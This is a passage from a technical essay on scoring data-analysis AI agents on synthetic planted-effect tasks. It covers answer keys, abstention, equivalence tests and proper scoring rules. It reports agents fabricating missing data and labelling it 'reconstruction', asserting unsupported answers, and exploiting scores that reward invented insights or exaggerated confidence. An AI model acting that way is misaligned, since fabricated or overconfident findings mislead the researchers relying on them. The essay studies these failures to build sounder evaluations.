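# Scoring confidence and abstention of data-analysis agents on planted-effect tasks

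## Planted-effect tasks and what an agent's answer contains

A data-analysis agent is a program built around a large language model. It receives a dataset and a question, writes and runs code on the data, reads the output, chooses what to run next and eventually returns an answer. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, excludes from its definition models that answer in one shot without looking at intermediate results. It also describes why these agents are hard to trust: they can finish without an error message and still return a wrong result, which the survey calls a silent failure.

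A planted-effect task exposes silent failures on one kind of question, whether a relationship exists in the data. The task's maker writes a program that generates a synthetic dataset, decides in that program whether the relationship exists and how large it is, and gives the agent the data without the answer. The maker can then score both the agent's conclusion and its stated confidence. Confidence matters because agents, like anyone, will often be wrong when the evidence is weak. A researcher can tolerate those errors if the agent is wrong more often when it says "60% sure" than when it says "99% sure".

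### Building the task

The idea of a planted-effect task comes from statistics, where researchers often test methods by simulation. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) explains that simulation is useful because the process that generates the data supplies a true value, so one can measure how far a method's estimate is from it. A planted-effect task tests an agent in the same way.

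Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, built a full task of this kind around investment returns. The generating program produces each month's return $r$ from the previous month's value of a predictor $x$:

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $\beta$ is the planted effect. Liu chose $\beta$ so that the predictor explains 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1% of the variance in returns. The agent receives 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors. At most one candidate predicts returns, and its position is random. Of the 350 datasets in the main experiment, 110 are null datasets, in which no candidate predicts returns. Liu also rescaled the series at random and flipped the sign of some to make them harder for an agent to recognise. Liu held back a further 360 months, on which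 a separate program scores the agent's forecasts.

Planted size, noise and number of rows together settle how hard the task is. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, turned this into a dial. They took real datasets, computed the part of the outcome that a regression on the other columns predicts, and added fresh noise to it with standard deviation

$$\sigma_\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\text{signal}) \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PVE}}{\mathrm{PVE}}}$$

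where PVE is the proportion of variance that the signal should explain. At a PVE of 10% the noise is three times as large as the signal, and at 1% about ten times. Statisticians call a design that keeps part of a real dataset and plants a known truth in it a plasmode simulation. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses one to compare methods for auditing language models.

To make a null dataset, the maker can set the effect to zero in the program or shuffle an existing dataset. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column independently. This breaks every relationship in the data, not only the one being tested, which can reveal the shuffling if, for example, height and weight are no longer correlated. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes shuffling only the outcome, which preserves the correlations among the other columns.

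A null dataset can appear to contain an effect. In 41 of 80 null datasets that Liu examined, the best of the eight predictors passed the usual significance test before correcting for having tried eight. Makers can also plant patterns by accident. In an earlier version, Liu drew the noise from a finite pool of real residuals, so stretches of returns repeated, and some of the agents' models matched the repeats and used them to forecast the next month. Liu therefore took the main error rates from datasets with freshly generated normal noise.

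### Effects, errors and p-values

Here, an effect is a relationship of nonzero size in the program that generates the data, such as a difference between the true averages of two groups. The groups' averages in any sample will differ a little even if the program contains no effect.

An agent's false-positive rate is the share of null datasets on which it reports an effect. Its detection rate is the share of datasets with a planted effect on which it reports one. Liu counts a detection even when the agent picks the wrong predictor, which is generous. Neither rate means much alone, since an agent that always reports an effect detects every planted one.

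Statistical power is the probability that a procedure detects an effect of a given size. It rises with effect size and the number of rows, and falls with noise and the strictness of the procedure. An agent's detection rate at a given planted size estimates its power at that size.

A p-value is the probability, if there were no effect, of getting data at least as far from "no difference" as the observed data. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the analysis was fixed in advance, that rule produces false positives on 5% of datasets with no effect. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, explain why agents make this condition hard to meet. Suppose an agent studying the minimum wage analyses teenagers and adults, then reports whichever group shows the larger response. Each p-value would have been valid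 if its group had been chosen beforehand, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds when the choice depends on the same data, even if the agent wasn't looking for a favourable result.

### Why the truth has to be known

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data from a large American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods. The first agent reported an association with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported an estimate of practically zero, with a p-value of 0.855. If each had also reported 90% confidence, at least one would have been badly overconfident, but we could not tell which from the survey data. Fa and Culjak argue that settling such a question requires new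 experiments rather than further analysis of the same data.

Even if the true answer were known, one claim would not be enough to grade an agent's confidence. An agent that gives a claim 80% may be right to do so even if the claim turns out false, since one in five such claims should be false. Checking the agent's confidence therefore requires many claims with known outcomes. A real dataset usually provides one claim and no known outcome, while a program that generates datasets can provide as many claims with known outcomes as we can run the agent on.

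Planted-effect tasks differ somewhat from real work. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* likens simulation to laboratory studies in medicine, where the experimenter controls everything and knows the truth but remains unsure how the method will perform in the much messier world outside. A task designer can also bias the result without noticing. *Analysis validation has been neglected in the Age of Reproducibility* criticises investigators who test a new method on data that follow exactly the assumptions of that method. Similarly, a program that generates data with normal noise and one straight-line effect favours an agent that runs only an ordinary regression. Liu concedes that the returns task may understate the value of more complex forecasts for this reason.

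The maker also chooses the share of null datasets. It was 31% in Liu's main experiment, but nobody knows the share among the questions researchers actually put to agents. Confidence that is accurate at one share can be far off at another, so good calibration on synthetic data does not necessarily carry over to real questions.

*AllotNet* (2026) notes in its review of planted ground truth that some planted structure is provably unrecoverable, because it lies below the threshold at which any method could find it. The answer key then lists an effect even though the dataset cannot support that claim, and a score that treats "cannot tell" as a failure penalises the best available answer.

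### What benchmarks scored before confidence

Earlier benchmarks for these agents mostly compared the agent's analysis, or its finding, with a reference. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) uses 12 real datasets with research questions from the scientific literature, such as whether referees give more red cards to soccer players with darker skin. Eleven expert analysts worked through the questions independently and judged one another's choices. BLADE scores an agent on whether its choice of variables, data transformations and statistical model matches choices the experts considered justified, not on whether it answers the research question correctly.

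*DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2025) shifted scoring from the agent's analysis to its finding. It has 264 tasks derived from published papers and 903 synthetic tasks generated by language models. Each task has a single target hypothesis, made up of a context, some variables and a relationship between them, and the score measures how well the agent's hypothesis matches it. The best system at the time scored 25%.

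*InsightBench* (2024) used planted findings in 100 business datasets. According to *DataSTORM* (2026), it scores each planted insight by its best match among all the insights the agent reported. An agent can therefore add any number of invented insights without lowering its score.

P-Bench, assembled by Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) in *Fisher-R1*, comes closer to the question of evidence. It has 425 hypothesis tests on real data and compares the agent's p-value and decision with those of a reference analysis. This is a useful check of statistical competence, but if the original finding was a false positive, an agent that reproduces it gets full marks. Miao and colleagues trained their own agent on synthetic tasks that have the same problem. Some of these tasks contain no effect, but the answer key comes from running the reference method on the simulated data, so if a null dataset happens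 to give a p-value of 0.03, the correct answer is "reject".

### What there is to score

A planted-effect task can require an agent to report more than a finding. The most basic part of an answer is the verdict, which is "effect", "no effect" or "cannot tell". "Cannot tell" is an abstention, whereas "no effect" is a claim that can be wrong. Its exact meaning depends on how small an effect must be to count as none.

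The agent can also give a probability with its verdict, and the task has to specify which event that probability refers to. Liu's agents state the probability that their forecasting model will beat the historical average over the 360 hidden months. This differs from the probability that a real predictor exists, because a real but weak predictor can easily fail to beat the average over that period. Rewolinski and colleagues ask for a number from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes"). This number is convenient for comparing runs, but a 70 need not mean a 70% probability of any event.

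The agent can also estimate the size of the effect and give an interval, for example "0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.56". The maker knows the planted size and can easily check how often such intervals contain it. Intervals are also somewhat useful to readers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds that people make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain an interval is.

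The last part of the answer is the written claim, the sentence in the report that a busy reader will remember. The agent may write that group B "scores higher" or that the data "weakly suggest" it, and the wording may not match the number beside it.

### A running example

The simplest useful case has two groups, A and B, with 100 rows each. Within each group, the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The generating program flips a fair coin and adds 0.3 to every outcome in group B if it lands heads. The agent knows all of this except the result of the flip. A difference of 0.3 would explain about 2% of the variance in the outcome, so the effect is small, though larger than any in Liu's datasets.

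Let $d$ be the observed average of B minus the observed average of A. Each average has variance 1/100, so $d$ has variance 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. It scatters around 0.3 if the program planted the effect and around 0 if not, with the same spread either way. The ratio of the two normal curves at the observed $d$ gives the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{\exp\left(-(d-0.3)^2/0.04\right)}{\exp\left(-d^2/0.04\right)} = \exp\left(\frac{0.6d-0.09}{0.04}\right) = \exp(15d-2.25)$$

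Because the coin is fair, this ratio is also the odds that the dataset contains an effect. Converting odds to a probability gives

$$P(\text{effect} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(15d-2.25))}$$

This is the answer of an ideal analyst, a calculation that uses the data, the generating program and the share of null datasets. An agent with the same data can do better only by luck.

| Observed difference $d$ | p-value (two-sided) | Odds of an effect | Ideal analyst's probability |
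|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.048 | 7 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 to 9.5 | 0.10 |

The middle row is the most likely to mislead an agent. The dataset is exactly as likely to contain the effect as not, but many reports would call it "no effect" because the p-value of 0.29 is far from significant. The usual 5% test reaches significance only when the difference is at least about 0.28, so its power here is only 56%. Even when the two averages are identical, there is a 10% chance that the program added 0.3 and noise cancelled it.

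In the top row, the p-value is 0.048 and the ideal analyst is 88% certain that the effect is real, so scoring should not treat that p-value as 95% certainty. Reaching 95% would take a difference of about 0.35, which has a p-value of 0.014. The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. The p-value comes from the no-effect curve alone, so it leaves out how well the data fit the alternative and how common effects are. If the program planted an effect in one dataset out of ten, the same difference of 0.28 would leave the ideal analyst at 44%. A difference of −0.28 also has a p-value of 0.048, but the probability of the planted effect is then below 0.2%.

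Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, puts the odds of a real effect at about 3 to 1 when the p-value is 0.05, while people tend to infer 19 to 1. The odds in the table are higher, at 7 to 1, because the ideal analyst knows which direction the effect would take. If the analyst sees the p-value of 0.048 without the sign of the difference, the odds drop to 3.5 to 1, close to Colquhoun's figure.

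Outside a simulation, the risk of a false positive always depends on somebody's assumptions. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'*, concedes that there are infinitely many ways to calculate it and that his own choice was arbitrary. In a planted-effect task, the maker sets the assumptions by writing the size of the effect and the share of null datasets into the program. If the agent knows both, there is one correct probability for it to report on each dataset. An agent that states 0.95 at a difference of 0.28 is overconfident by seven percentage points, even if that dataset does contain the effect.

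## What "no detectable effect" can mean

Suppose an agent analyses the two-group dataset, finds a difference of 0.15 with a p-value of 0.29, and reports "no detectable effect". This is hard to grade because the phrase fits at least five situations that call for different actions. If there is no effect, or only a trivial one, the researcher can drop the question. If the sample was too small, they should collect more rows. If the question can't be answered with this kind of data at any sample size, they need a different study. If the code failed, they should fix it.

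### Five situations behind one phrase

A synthetic generator can produce each of these situations on demand. In the simplest, no effect exists. The program generates 1,000 rows per group and adds nothing to group B, and the observed difference is 0.02. If an analyst knows that the program adds either 0.3 or nothing, the odds are about 300 million to 1 that it added nothing. The analyst can be this certain only because the alternative is known. Outside a simulation, statistics cannot support the claim that an effect is exactly zero, because a real effect could always be too small for the study to detect, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) points out.

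An effect can also be real but too small to matter. Here the program adds 0.02 to group B and generates 10,000 rows per group. If the observed difference is also 0.02, the p-value is 0.16 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. "No effect" is false, but believing it does no harm to someone who only cares about differences above 0.1. With 50,000 rows per group, the same observed difference would have a p-value of 0.002, but the effect would still be too small to matter to that person.

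In another case the effect may be large enough to matter, but the sample is too small to show it reliably. If the program adds 0.3 and generates only 20 rows per group, the usual 5% test misses the effect in 84% of datasets. The test also finds nothing in 95% of null datasets, so a non-significant result hardly helps to distinguish datasets with the effect from those without it. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a clinical trial with this problem. The trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, when a calculation had called for 1,800. If the treatments differed by an amount doctors would care about, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result, the same as the usual test's false-positive rate. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval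 included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

More rows do not always help determine whether an effect exists. Suppose group B consists of treated patients from one clinic and group A of untreated patients from another, and the clinics themselves may differ. A program that adds nothing to either group generates data with the same distribution as one that adds 0.3 to group B for the treatment and subtracts 0.3 for the clinic, so even a million rows could not reveal which program ran. Statisticians call such a treatment effect unidentified. A larger sample makes it more tempting to conclude, mistakenly, that the treatment has been shown to have no effect, because the interval for the difference between the groups shrinks around zero. In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, the correct answer for unidentified effects is to abstain,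 even though the agent always receives a dataset.

Finally, the analysis may have failed. For example, suppose the program plants an effect of 0.3, generates 1,000 rows per group and writes nearly all the outcomes with decimal commas. A careless conversion discards those rows, and the test runs without an error on the remaining ten. The resulting p-value provides almost no information about the full dataset. An agent that notices the problem should repair the file and continue, or report the failure if it cannot.

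Agents sometimes invent the missing data instead. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining results from published studies and could not read the numbers in one source because the tables were images. It made up averages from assumed baselines, then reported pooled effect sizes with intervals and p-values. Some of its inputs were real and it labeled the step "reconstruction", but its main conclusion about the dose depended on the invented numbers.

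### What a sample can rule out

A p-value above 0.05 is compatible with all five situations. To tell whether the effect is absent or the sample was too small to show it, we have to work out which effects the sample was large enough to detect.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a power calculation in reverse: instead of computing power from an effect size, we fix the power and solve for the effect. For the running example, with 100 rows per group and a standard deviation of 1,

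$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.40$$

The 1.96 is the cutoff for significance, in standard errors. The 0.84 is how far beyond that cutoff the true effect must lie for 80% of samples to pass it. The planted effect of 0.3 is smaller than 0.40, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 175 rows per group.

The minimum detectable effect can separate informative null results from uninformative ones. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports market experiments in which several changes made no significant difference to how well the agents pooled their information. For communication between agents, the minimum detectable effect was about 7% of the outcome's standard deviation, so the result rules out anything much larger. For instructions telling agents to behave strategically, the experiment could rule out only large effects.

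It is better to compare the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect anyone would care about than with the estimate itself. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompt wording affects language models used as judges, calls an estimate underpowered if it is smaller than its own minimum detectable effect, as 13 of 24 estimates were on one task. *JudgeSense* correctly warns that a small estimate of this kind is not evidence of a small effect, but its criterion is poor. In the running example, the criterion would label a difference of 0.35 underpowered, although the p-value is 0.013.

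Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call this the smallest effect size of interest and stress that no universal rule sets it. They give the example of a drug that weakens muscle, perhaps by making it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that a pH change of about 0.3 could explain the weakness, so a researcher might treat any change within ±0.1 as too small to explain it. The maker of a planted-effect task has to choose a similar threshold and tell the agent what it is.

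Once there is a bound, an equivalence test can support "no effect". It reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst assumes that the effect is at least as large as the bound, first in one direction and then in the other, and tries to reject both assumptions. If each test uses a 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the bounds. In the running example the 90% interval is $d \pm 0.23$. With bounds of ±0.3, three observed differences give three different results:

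- At $d = 0$, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.23. It lies inside the bounds, so the test supports "no effect".
- At $d = 0.15$, it runs from −0.08 to 0.38. This includes both zero and 0.3, so the data settle nothing.
- At $d = 0.28$, it runs from 0.05 to 0.51, and the ordinary test is just significant.

Lakens calls the middle result "undetermined".

Equivalence is hard to establish with small samples. With 100 rows per group and bounds of ±0.3, the observed difference must be within 0.067 of zero, which happens in only 37% of null datasets. Another 5% are false positives, and the remaining 58% are undetermined. According to Lakens, 80% power requires 191 rows per group with bounds of ±0.3, and 429 with bounds of ±0.2. With bounds of ±0.2 and only 100 rows per group, no dataset could pass, because the confidence interval would be wider than the range between the bounds.

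The choice of bound alone can also change the conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses experiments in which one estimate was −0.10 standard deviations. That result was inconclusive with bounds of ±0.20 and passed with bounds of ±0.25.

Passing an equivalence test also doesn't make it 95% certain that there is no effect. In the running example, a difference of 0.067 just passes, but the ideal analyst still gives a 22% chance that the program planted the effect. If a fair coin decides whether the program plants the effect, 11% of this test's "no effect" verdicts would be wrong.

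Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that researchers treat the finding as showing no effect in 76–85% of such articles, and explicitly discuss the possibility that the study missed a real effect in only 4–8%. None of the 599 articles specified a smallest effect of interest. Language models learn from scientific writing, so they may well have learned to treat non-significant findings the same way. But agents can also make the opposite error. Rewolinski and colleagues observed them reading too much into estimates that were not significant.

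### Three answer keys

Suppose the coin landed heads, the program added 0.3 to group B, and noise reduced the observed difference to 0.15. The answer key could contain the planted value, the result of a reference test on the actual sample, or the ideal analyst's probability. The first row of the table shows this dataset, and the other two rows show other cases where these keys differ.

| Dataset | Planted value | Reference test (two-sided, 5%) | Ideal analyst's probability |
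|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 added, $d = 0.15$ | Effect | Not significant | 0.50 |
| 0.3 added, $d = 0$ | Effect | Not significant | 0.10 |
| Nothing added, $d = 0.28$ | No effect | Significant | 0.88 |

If the maker treats "not significant" as "no effect", as often happens, the correct verdict on the first dataset is "effect" under one key, "no effect" under another and "cannot tell" under the third.

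Liu scores agents against the planted value, which is true, requires no computation, and favours no statistical method. But this scoring can penalise good judgment. In the second row, "no effect" is the best verdict the data allow, yet an agent that gives it is scored as wrong. When an agent has to choose between "effect" and "no effect", even the most accurate rule, which is to answer "effect" whenever $d$ exceeds 0.15, is right in only 86% of datasets, so a maker who expects 100% will mistake the effect of noise for incompetence.

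This bad luck averages out over many datasets, though, and the planted value is exactly what we need for checking stated probabilities.

An answer key based on a reference test doesn't penalize the agent for lacking information, since the test uses the same rows the agent had. It also works on real data, where nobody knows the truth. Miao and colleagues use such a key for their synthetic training tasks. In Liu's experiment, the reference test, a set of regressions corrected for multiple testing, found a predictor in only 56% of the 80 datasets with the strongest planted signal, so a key based on it would contradict the planted value in the other 44%.

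In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) show why an answer key should depend on the data. They took questions about gene activity in individual cells from an existing benchmark and computed the answer that the supplied data support for each one. Of the 22 questions the data could settle, they dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer. They then removed the evidence from the data files for the other 18. No answer had enough support in the edited data, but agents often kept their original answer, and the benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit. One agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the dataset and named it anyway, as "the only option left".

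However, a single significance test is a weak standard for what data support. The key counts the test's errors as correct answers, as in the third row. It also favors agents that copy the reference test over more accurate ones. In the running example, an agent that copies the test scores 100% against the key but is right about the program in 76% of datasets. An agent that follows the most accurate rule is right about the program in 86% of datasets but is marked wrong in 22%.

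Adding an equivalence test to the key helps, because it changes the answer for the first dataset to "cannot tell". But at $d = -0.1$ the two tests also give "cannot tell", since the interval extends below −0.3. The ideal analyst is 98% sure there is no effect in that case, because this program never plants a negative one.

The ideal analyst's probability is based on everything the agent could know. It differs between the first two datasets, which the significance test treats alike, and it doesn't depend on how the coin fell. An agent that states 50% on the first dataset is correct.

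This key is only fair if the agent knows what the ideal analyst knows. At $d = 0.15$ the data are equally likely with and without the effect, so the probability stays where it started, which is 50% if a fair coin decides whether to plant an effect but 10% if the program plants one in one dataset out of ten. An agent that hasn't been told this share can only guess it, and its grade would depend on the guess. The probability can also be hard to calculate. It has a one-line formula for two groups and one possible effect, but with eight candidate predictors and unknown effect sizes, a maker may have to approximate it by generating many datasets and counting how many of those similar to the agent's contain an effect. A mistake in that calculation would corrupt every grade, whereas the planted value can be read directly from the program.

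The answer keys have different uses. When the sample cannot reveal a planted effect, the right verdict is the one supported by the ideal analyst's probability. At $d = 0.15$, that verdict is "cannot tell". The planted value should be used to check whether stated probabilities were accurate over many datasets. A reference test is useful for checking that the agent did its statistics properly, but its result shouldn't be treated as the truth.

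### The labels a task needs

When $d = 0.15$, a task that offers only "effect" and "no effect" forces an agent to assert something it should believe with 50% probability. Adding a third option helps little if its wording is vague. Liu's agents can conclude that their model will beat the historical average, that it will not, or that they found no predictability and are stopping. An agent could choose the last option because it believes there is no predictor or because the evidence is too weak to say. If the dataset does contain a predictor, the answer counts as a failure to detect it in either case.

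So the possible verdicts must include at least "effect", "no effect" and "cannot tell", where "no effect" means that any effect is smaller than the smallest effect of interest. That verdict then covers both absent and negligible effects, which no finite sample can reliably separate when the effect may be arbitrarily small. If the bound is 0.1, the correct verdict for the difference of 0.02 in 50,000 rows per group is "no effect", however small the p-value.

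An agent that answers "cannot tell" should say whether there is too little data or the data cannot identify the effect. In the two-clinic example, an agent that abstains and recommends a larger sample has chosen the right verdict but misunderstood the problem, because a larger sample would not identify the effect.

A failed analysis needs its own status, separate from the three verdicts. An agent that answers "cannot tell" is making a claim about the dataset, which the dataset's maker can check. If crashes, which provide no information about the dataset, were given the same label, an agent whose code broke on every difficult task would look cautious.

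The maker should also check that the data could support each label. If "no effect" requires passing an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.2, 100 rows per group are too few, and the label would never be the correct answer.

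## Stated confidence and proper scoring rules

A verdict does not show how strong the evidence behind it is. In the running example, an effect is more likely than not at observed differences of both 0.16 and 0.6, but the ideal analyst's probability is 54% at 0.16 and 99.9% at 0.6. An agent can express the strength of its evidence by stating a probability, which the maker then has to score. Scoring it well is hard because many natural scores don't reward an agent for stating the probability it believes, and some reward it for stating a different one.

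Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, describes weather forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

### Propriety and its proof

A scoring rule is a function $S(q,a)$ that assigns a number to each stated probability $q$ and outcome $a$, where $a$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here a lower number is better. An agent that believes the event has probability $p$ and states $q$ expects a score of

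$$\bar S(q;p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

The rule is proper if $\bar S(p;p) \le \bar S(q;p)$ for every $p$ and $q$, meaning that no other statement has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition with the sign reversed, because its scores are rewards.

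The best-known strictly proper rules are these:

| Rule | Score if the event happened | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(1-q)^2$ | $q^2$ |
| Logarithmic | $-\ln q$ | $-\ln(1-q)$ |
| Spherical | $1-\dfrac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ | $1-\dfrac{1-q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ |

Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one in the table. Both versions are still in use. An agent that always states 50% scores 0.25 on the table's version and 0.50 on Brier's, so interpreting a published score requires knowing which version it uses.

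For the Brier score, the proof of propriety is one line of algebra:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The agent cannot change $p(1-p)$, which depends only on how strong the evidence is. The other term, $(q-p)^2$, is the exact amount that misreporting confidence adds to the expected loss. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is best.

When the observed difference is 0.28, the ideal analyst's probability is 0.88. An agent that honestly states this probability has an expected Brier score of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. Stating 0.99 instead adds 0.11², which raises the expected score to about 0.118.

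The logarithmic score, or log score, goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, according to Gneiting and Raftery. Its expected value is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. The slope in $q$ is zero only at $q=p$, where the expected score is lowest. At a difference of 0.28, stating $p$ gives an expected log score of 0.37, and stating 0.99 raises it to 0.56.

A geometric proof shows that the spherical score is proper. If we draw the belief as an arrow with coordinates $(p, 1-p)$ and the statement as an arrow with coordinates $(q, 1-q)$, the expected score is 1 minus the product of the belief arrow's length and the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The expected score is therefore lowest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only at $q=p$.

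There are infinitely many other proper scores, so propriety narrows the choice of score without settling it. A plot of expected Brier score against $p$ shows why. The honest agent's expected score is the arch $p(1-p)$. For a fixed stated $q$, the expected score is a straight line that touches the arch at $p=q$ and lies above it everywhere else. At $p=0.88$, for example, the line for $q=0.99$ has height 0.118 and the arch has height 0.106. Any other arch that curves downward throughout produces a strictly proper score in the same way. Gneiting and Raftery prove this rigorously and credit the result to McCarthy and to Savage. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that Savage's 1971 paper used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

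### Accuracy and linear scores

Plain accuracy is not a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose the maker counts any stated probability above 50% as "effect" and any below as "no effect", then reports the share of correct answers. At a difference of 0.28, an agent's expected accuracy is 88% whether it states 0.51, 0.88 or 0.99. Exaggeration doesn't change the expected score, so any outside pressure towards confident answers, such as readers' preference for them, will lead agents to exaggerate.

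A linear score is worse, because it actively rewards exaggeration. It penalises the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so the agent expects

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p)$$

If $p$ is above one half, the expected penalty always falls as $q$ rises, so the agent does best to state 100%. If $p$ is below one half, it does best to state 0%. At a difference of 0.28, an honest agent expects a penalty of 0.21, while an agent that claims certainty expects 0.12. Absolute error is a good measure for many purposes, which probably makes it easy to use here by mistake. Gneiting and Raftery reject the corresponding score for continuous quantities, "despite its intuitive appeal".

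### Brier or log?

The proper scores differ when an agent overstates its confidence. The table gives the expected scores at a difference of 0.28, where 0.88 is right.

| Stated probability | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.118 | 0.41 | 0.122 |
| 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.37 | 0.112 |
| 0.99 | 0.118 | 0.56 | 0.119 |
| 0.999 | 0.120 | 0.83 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.120 | infinite | 0.120 |

If the correct probability is 0.88, the Brier score penalizes stated confidences of 0.77 and 0.99 equally, because each is off by 0.11. The errors differ much more in odds: the correct odds are about 7 to 1, while 0.77 implies about 3 to 1 and 0.99 implies 99 to 1. The log score penalizes the second error about five times as much as the first. The Brier score hardly changes above 0.99, so an agent that should say 0.88 is penalized only slightly more for saying 0.9999 than for saying 0.99. The spherical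 score penalizes overconfidence even less here, and there is little reason to prefer it.

The log score has the opposite problem. If an agent states 100% on one dataset out of 200 and is wrong, its average is infinite, and we can no longer distinguish it from an agent that was wrongly certain every time. This is fair in principle, since a finite noisy sample never justifies certainty, but language models usually state whole percentages. In the running example, even the ideal analyst's probability rounds to 0% or 100% on about 8% of datasets, and on roughly one dataset in 5,000 that rounded forecast is wrong. A run of a few thousand datasets could therefore easily give an infinite score to an agent whose only fault was rounding. The Brier score is less sensitive to rounding. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching models to state their confidence, proves that a version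 of the Brier score for whole percentages favours the percentage closest to the true probability.

The usual remedy is to clip the stated probabilities before taking logs. If the maker treats everything above 0.99 as 0.99 and everything below 0.01 as 0.01, the worst possible penalty is 4.6. An agent that believes 0.999 then gains nothing by reporting it instead of 0.99, so the score is no longer strictly proper at the extremes. The choice of limits is also arbitrary, and it affects the worst penalty, which rises to 6.9 with limits of 0.001 and 0.999. If agents report whole percentages, 0.005 and 0.995 are natural limits, because "100%" then means anything from 99.5% up.

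Another way to choose is to ask what readers will do with the probability. Suppose a reader acts on a claimed effect only if the stated probability exceeds a threshold $t$. Acting on an absent effect costs the reader $t$, and ignoring a real one costs $1-t$. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the reader's average cost is

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12(1-q)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \int_0^q t\,dt = \tfrac12 q^2$$

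for a real and an absent effect respectively. This is half the Brier score. If extreme thresholds count for more, with weight $1/(t(1-t))$, the same calculation gives exactly the log score. Gneiting and Raftery take this correspondence from work by Schervish, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to language models. They leave out thresholds very close to 0 and 1, which produces a clipped log score. A researcher deciding whether to spend a week on a follow-up study probably has a threshold somewhere in the middle, and the Brier score suits them. A pipeline that automatically publishes every finding above 99% needs a score that is sensitive at that end.

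The log score also reveals this kind of overconfidence with fewer datasets. Suppose one agent states 0.88 and another 0.99 on many datasets with a difference of 0.28. The effect is present in 88% of them, and the overconfident agent scores better on each of those. Over five such datasets, it has a 53% chance of finishing ahead under either score. The calibrated agent's average lead reaches twice its standard error after about 140 datasets with the Brier score and about 76 with the log score. This is a reason to distrust small leaderboards where only first place matters, since overstating confidence can help an agent win. Proper scoring rules favor honest confidence only for agents that aim for the best average score.

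The maker of a planted-effect task can avoid most of this wait if the ideal analyst's probability $p$ is computable. Averaging $(q-p)^2$ directly removes the randomness of individual outcomes from the score. The overconfident agent then receives a penalty of 0.012 on every dataset, including those where it happened to be right.

In an older argument for the log score, Robert Winkler distinguishes two uses of a payoff, keeping an assessor honest and evaluating the assessor afterwards, and finds that only a logarithmic payoff serves both. The log score is attractive for evaluation partly because, if the stated probabilities treat the datasets as independent, an agent's scores add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole series of outcomes. Whether that justifies the extra sensitivity to a few extreme answers depends on the use. For most planted-effect tasks, I expect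 the Brier score to work well as the main measure, with a clipped log score beside it to identify agents that state 99.9% too readily.

### Calibration and discrimination

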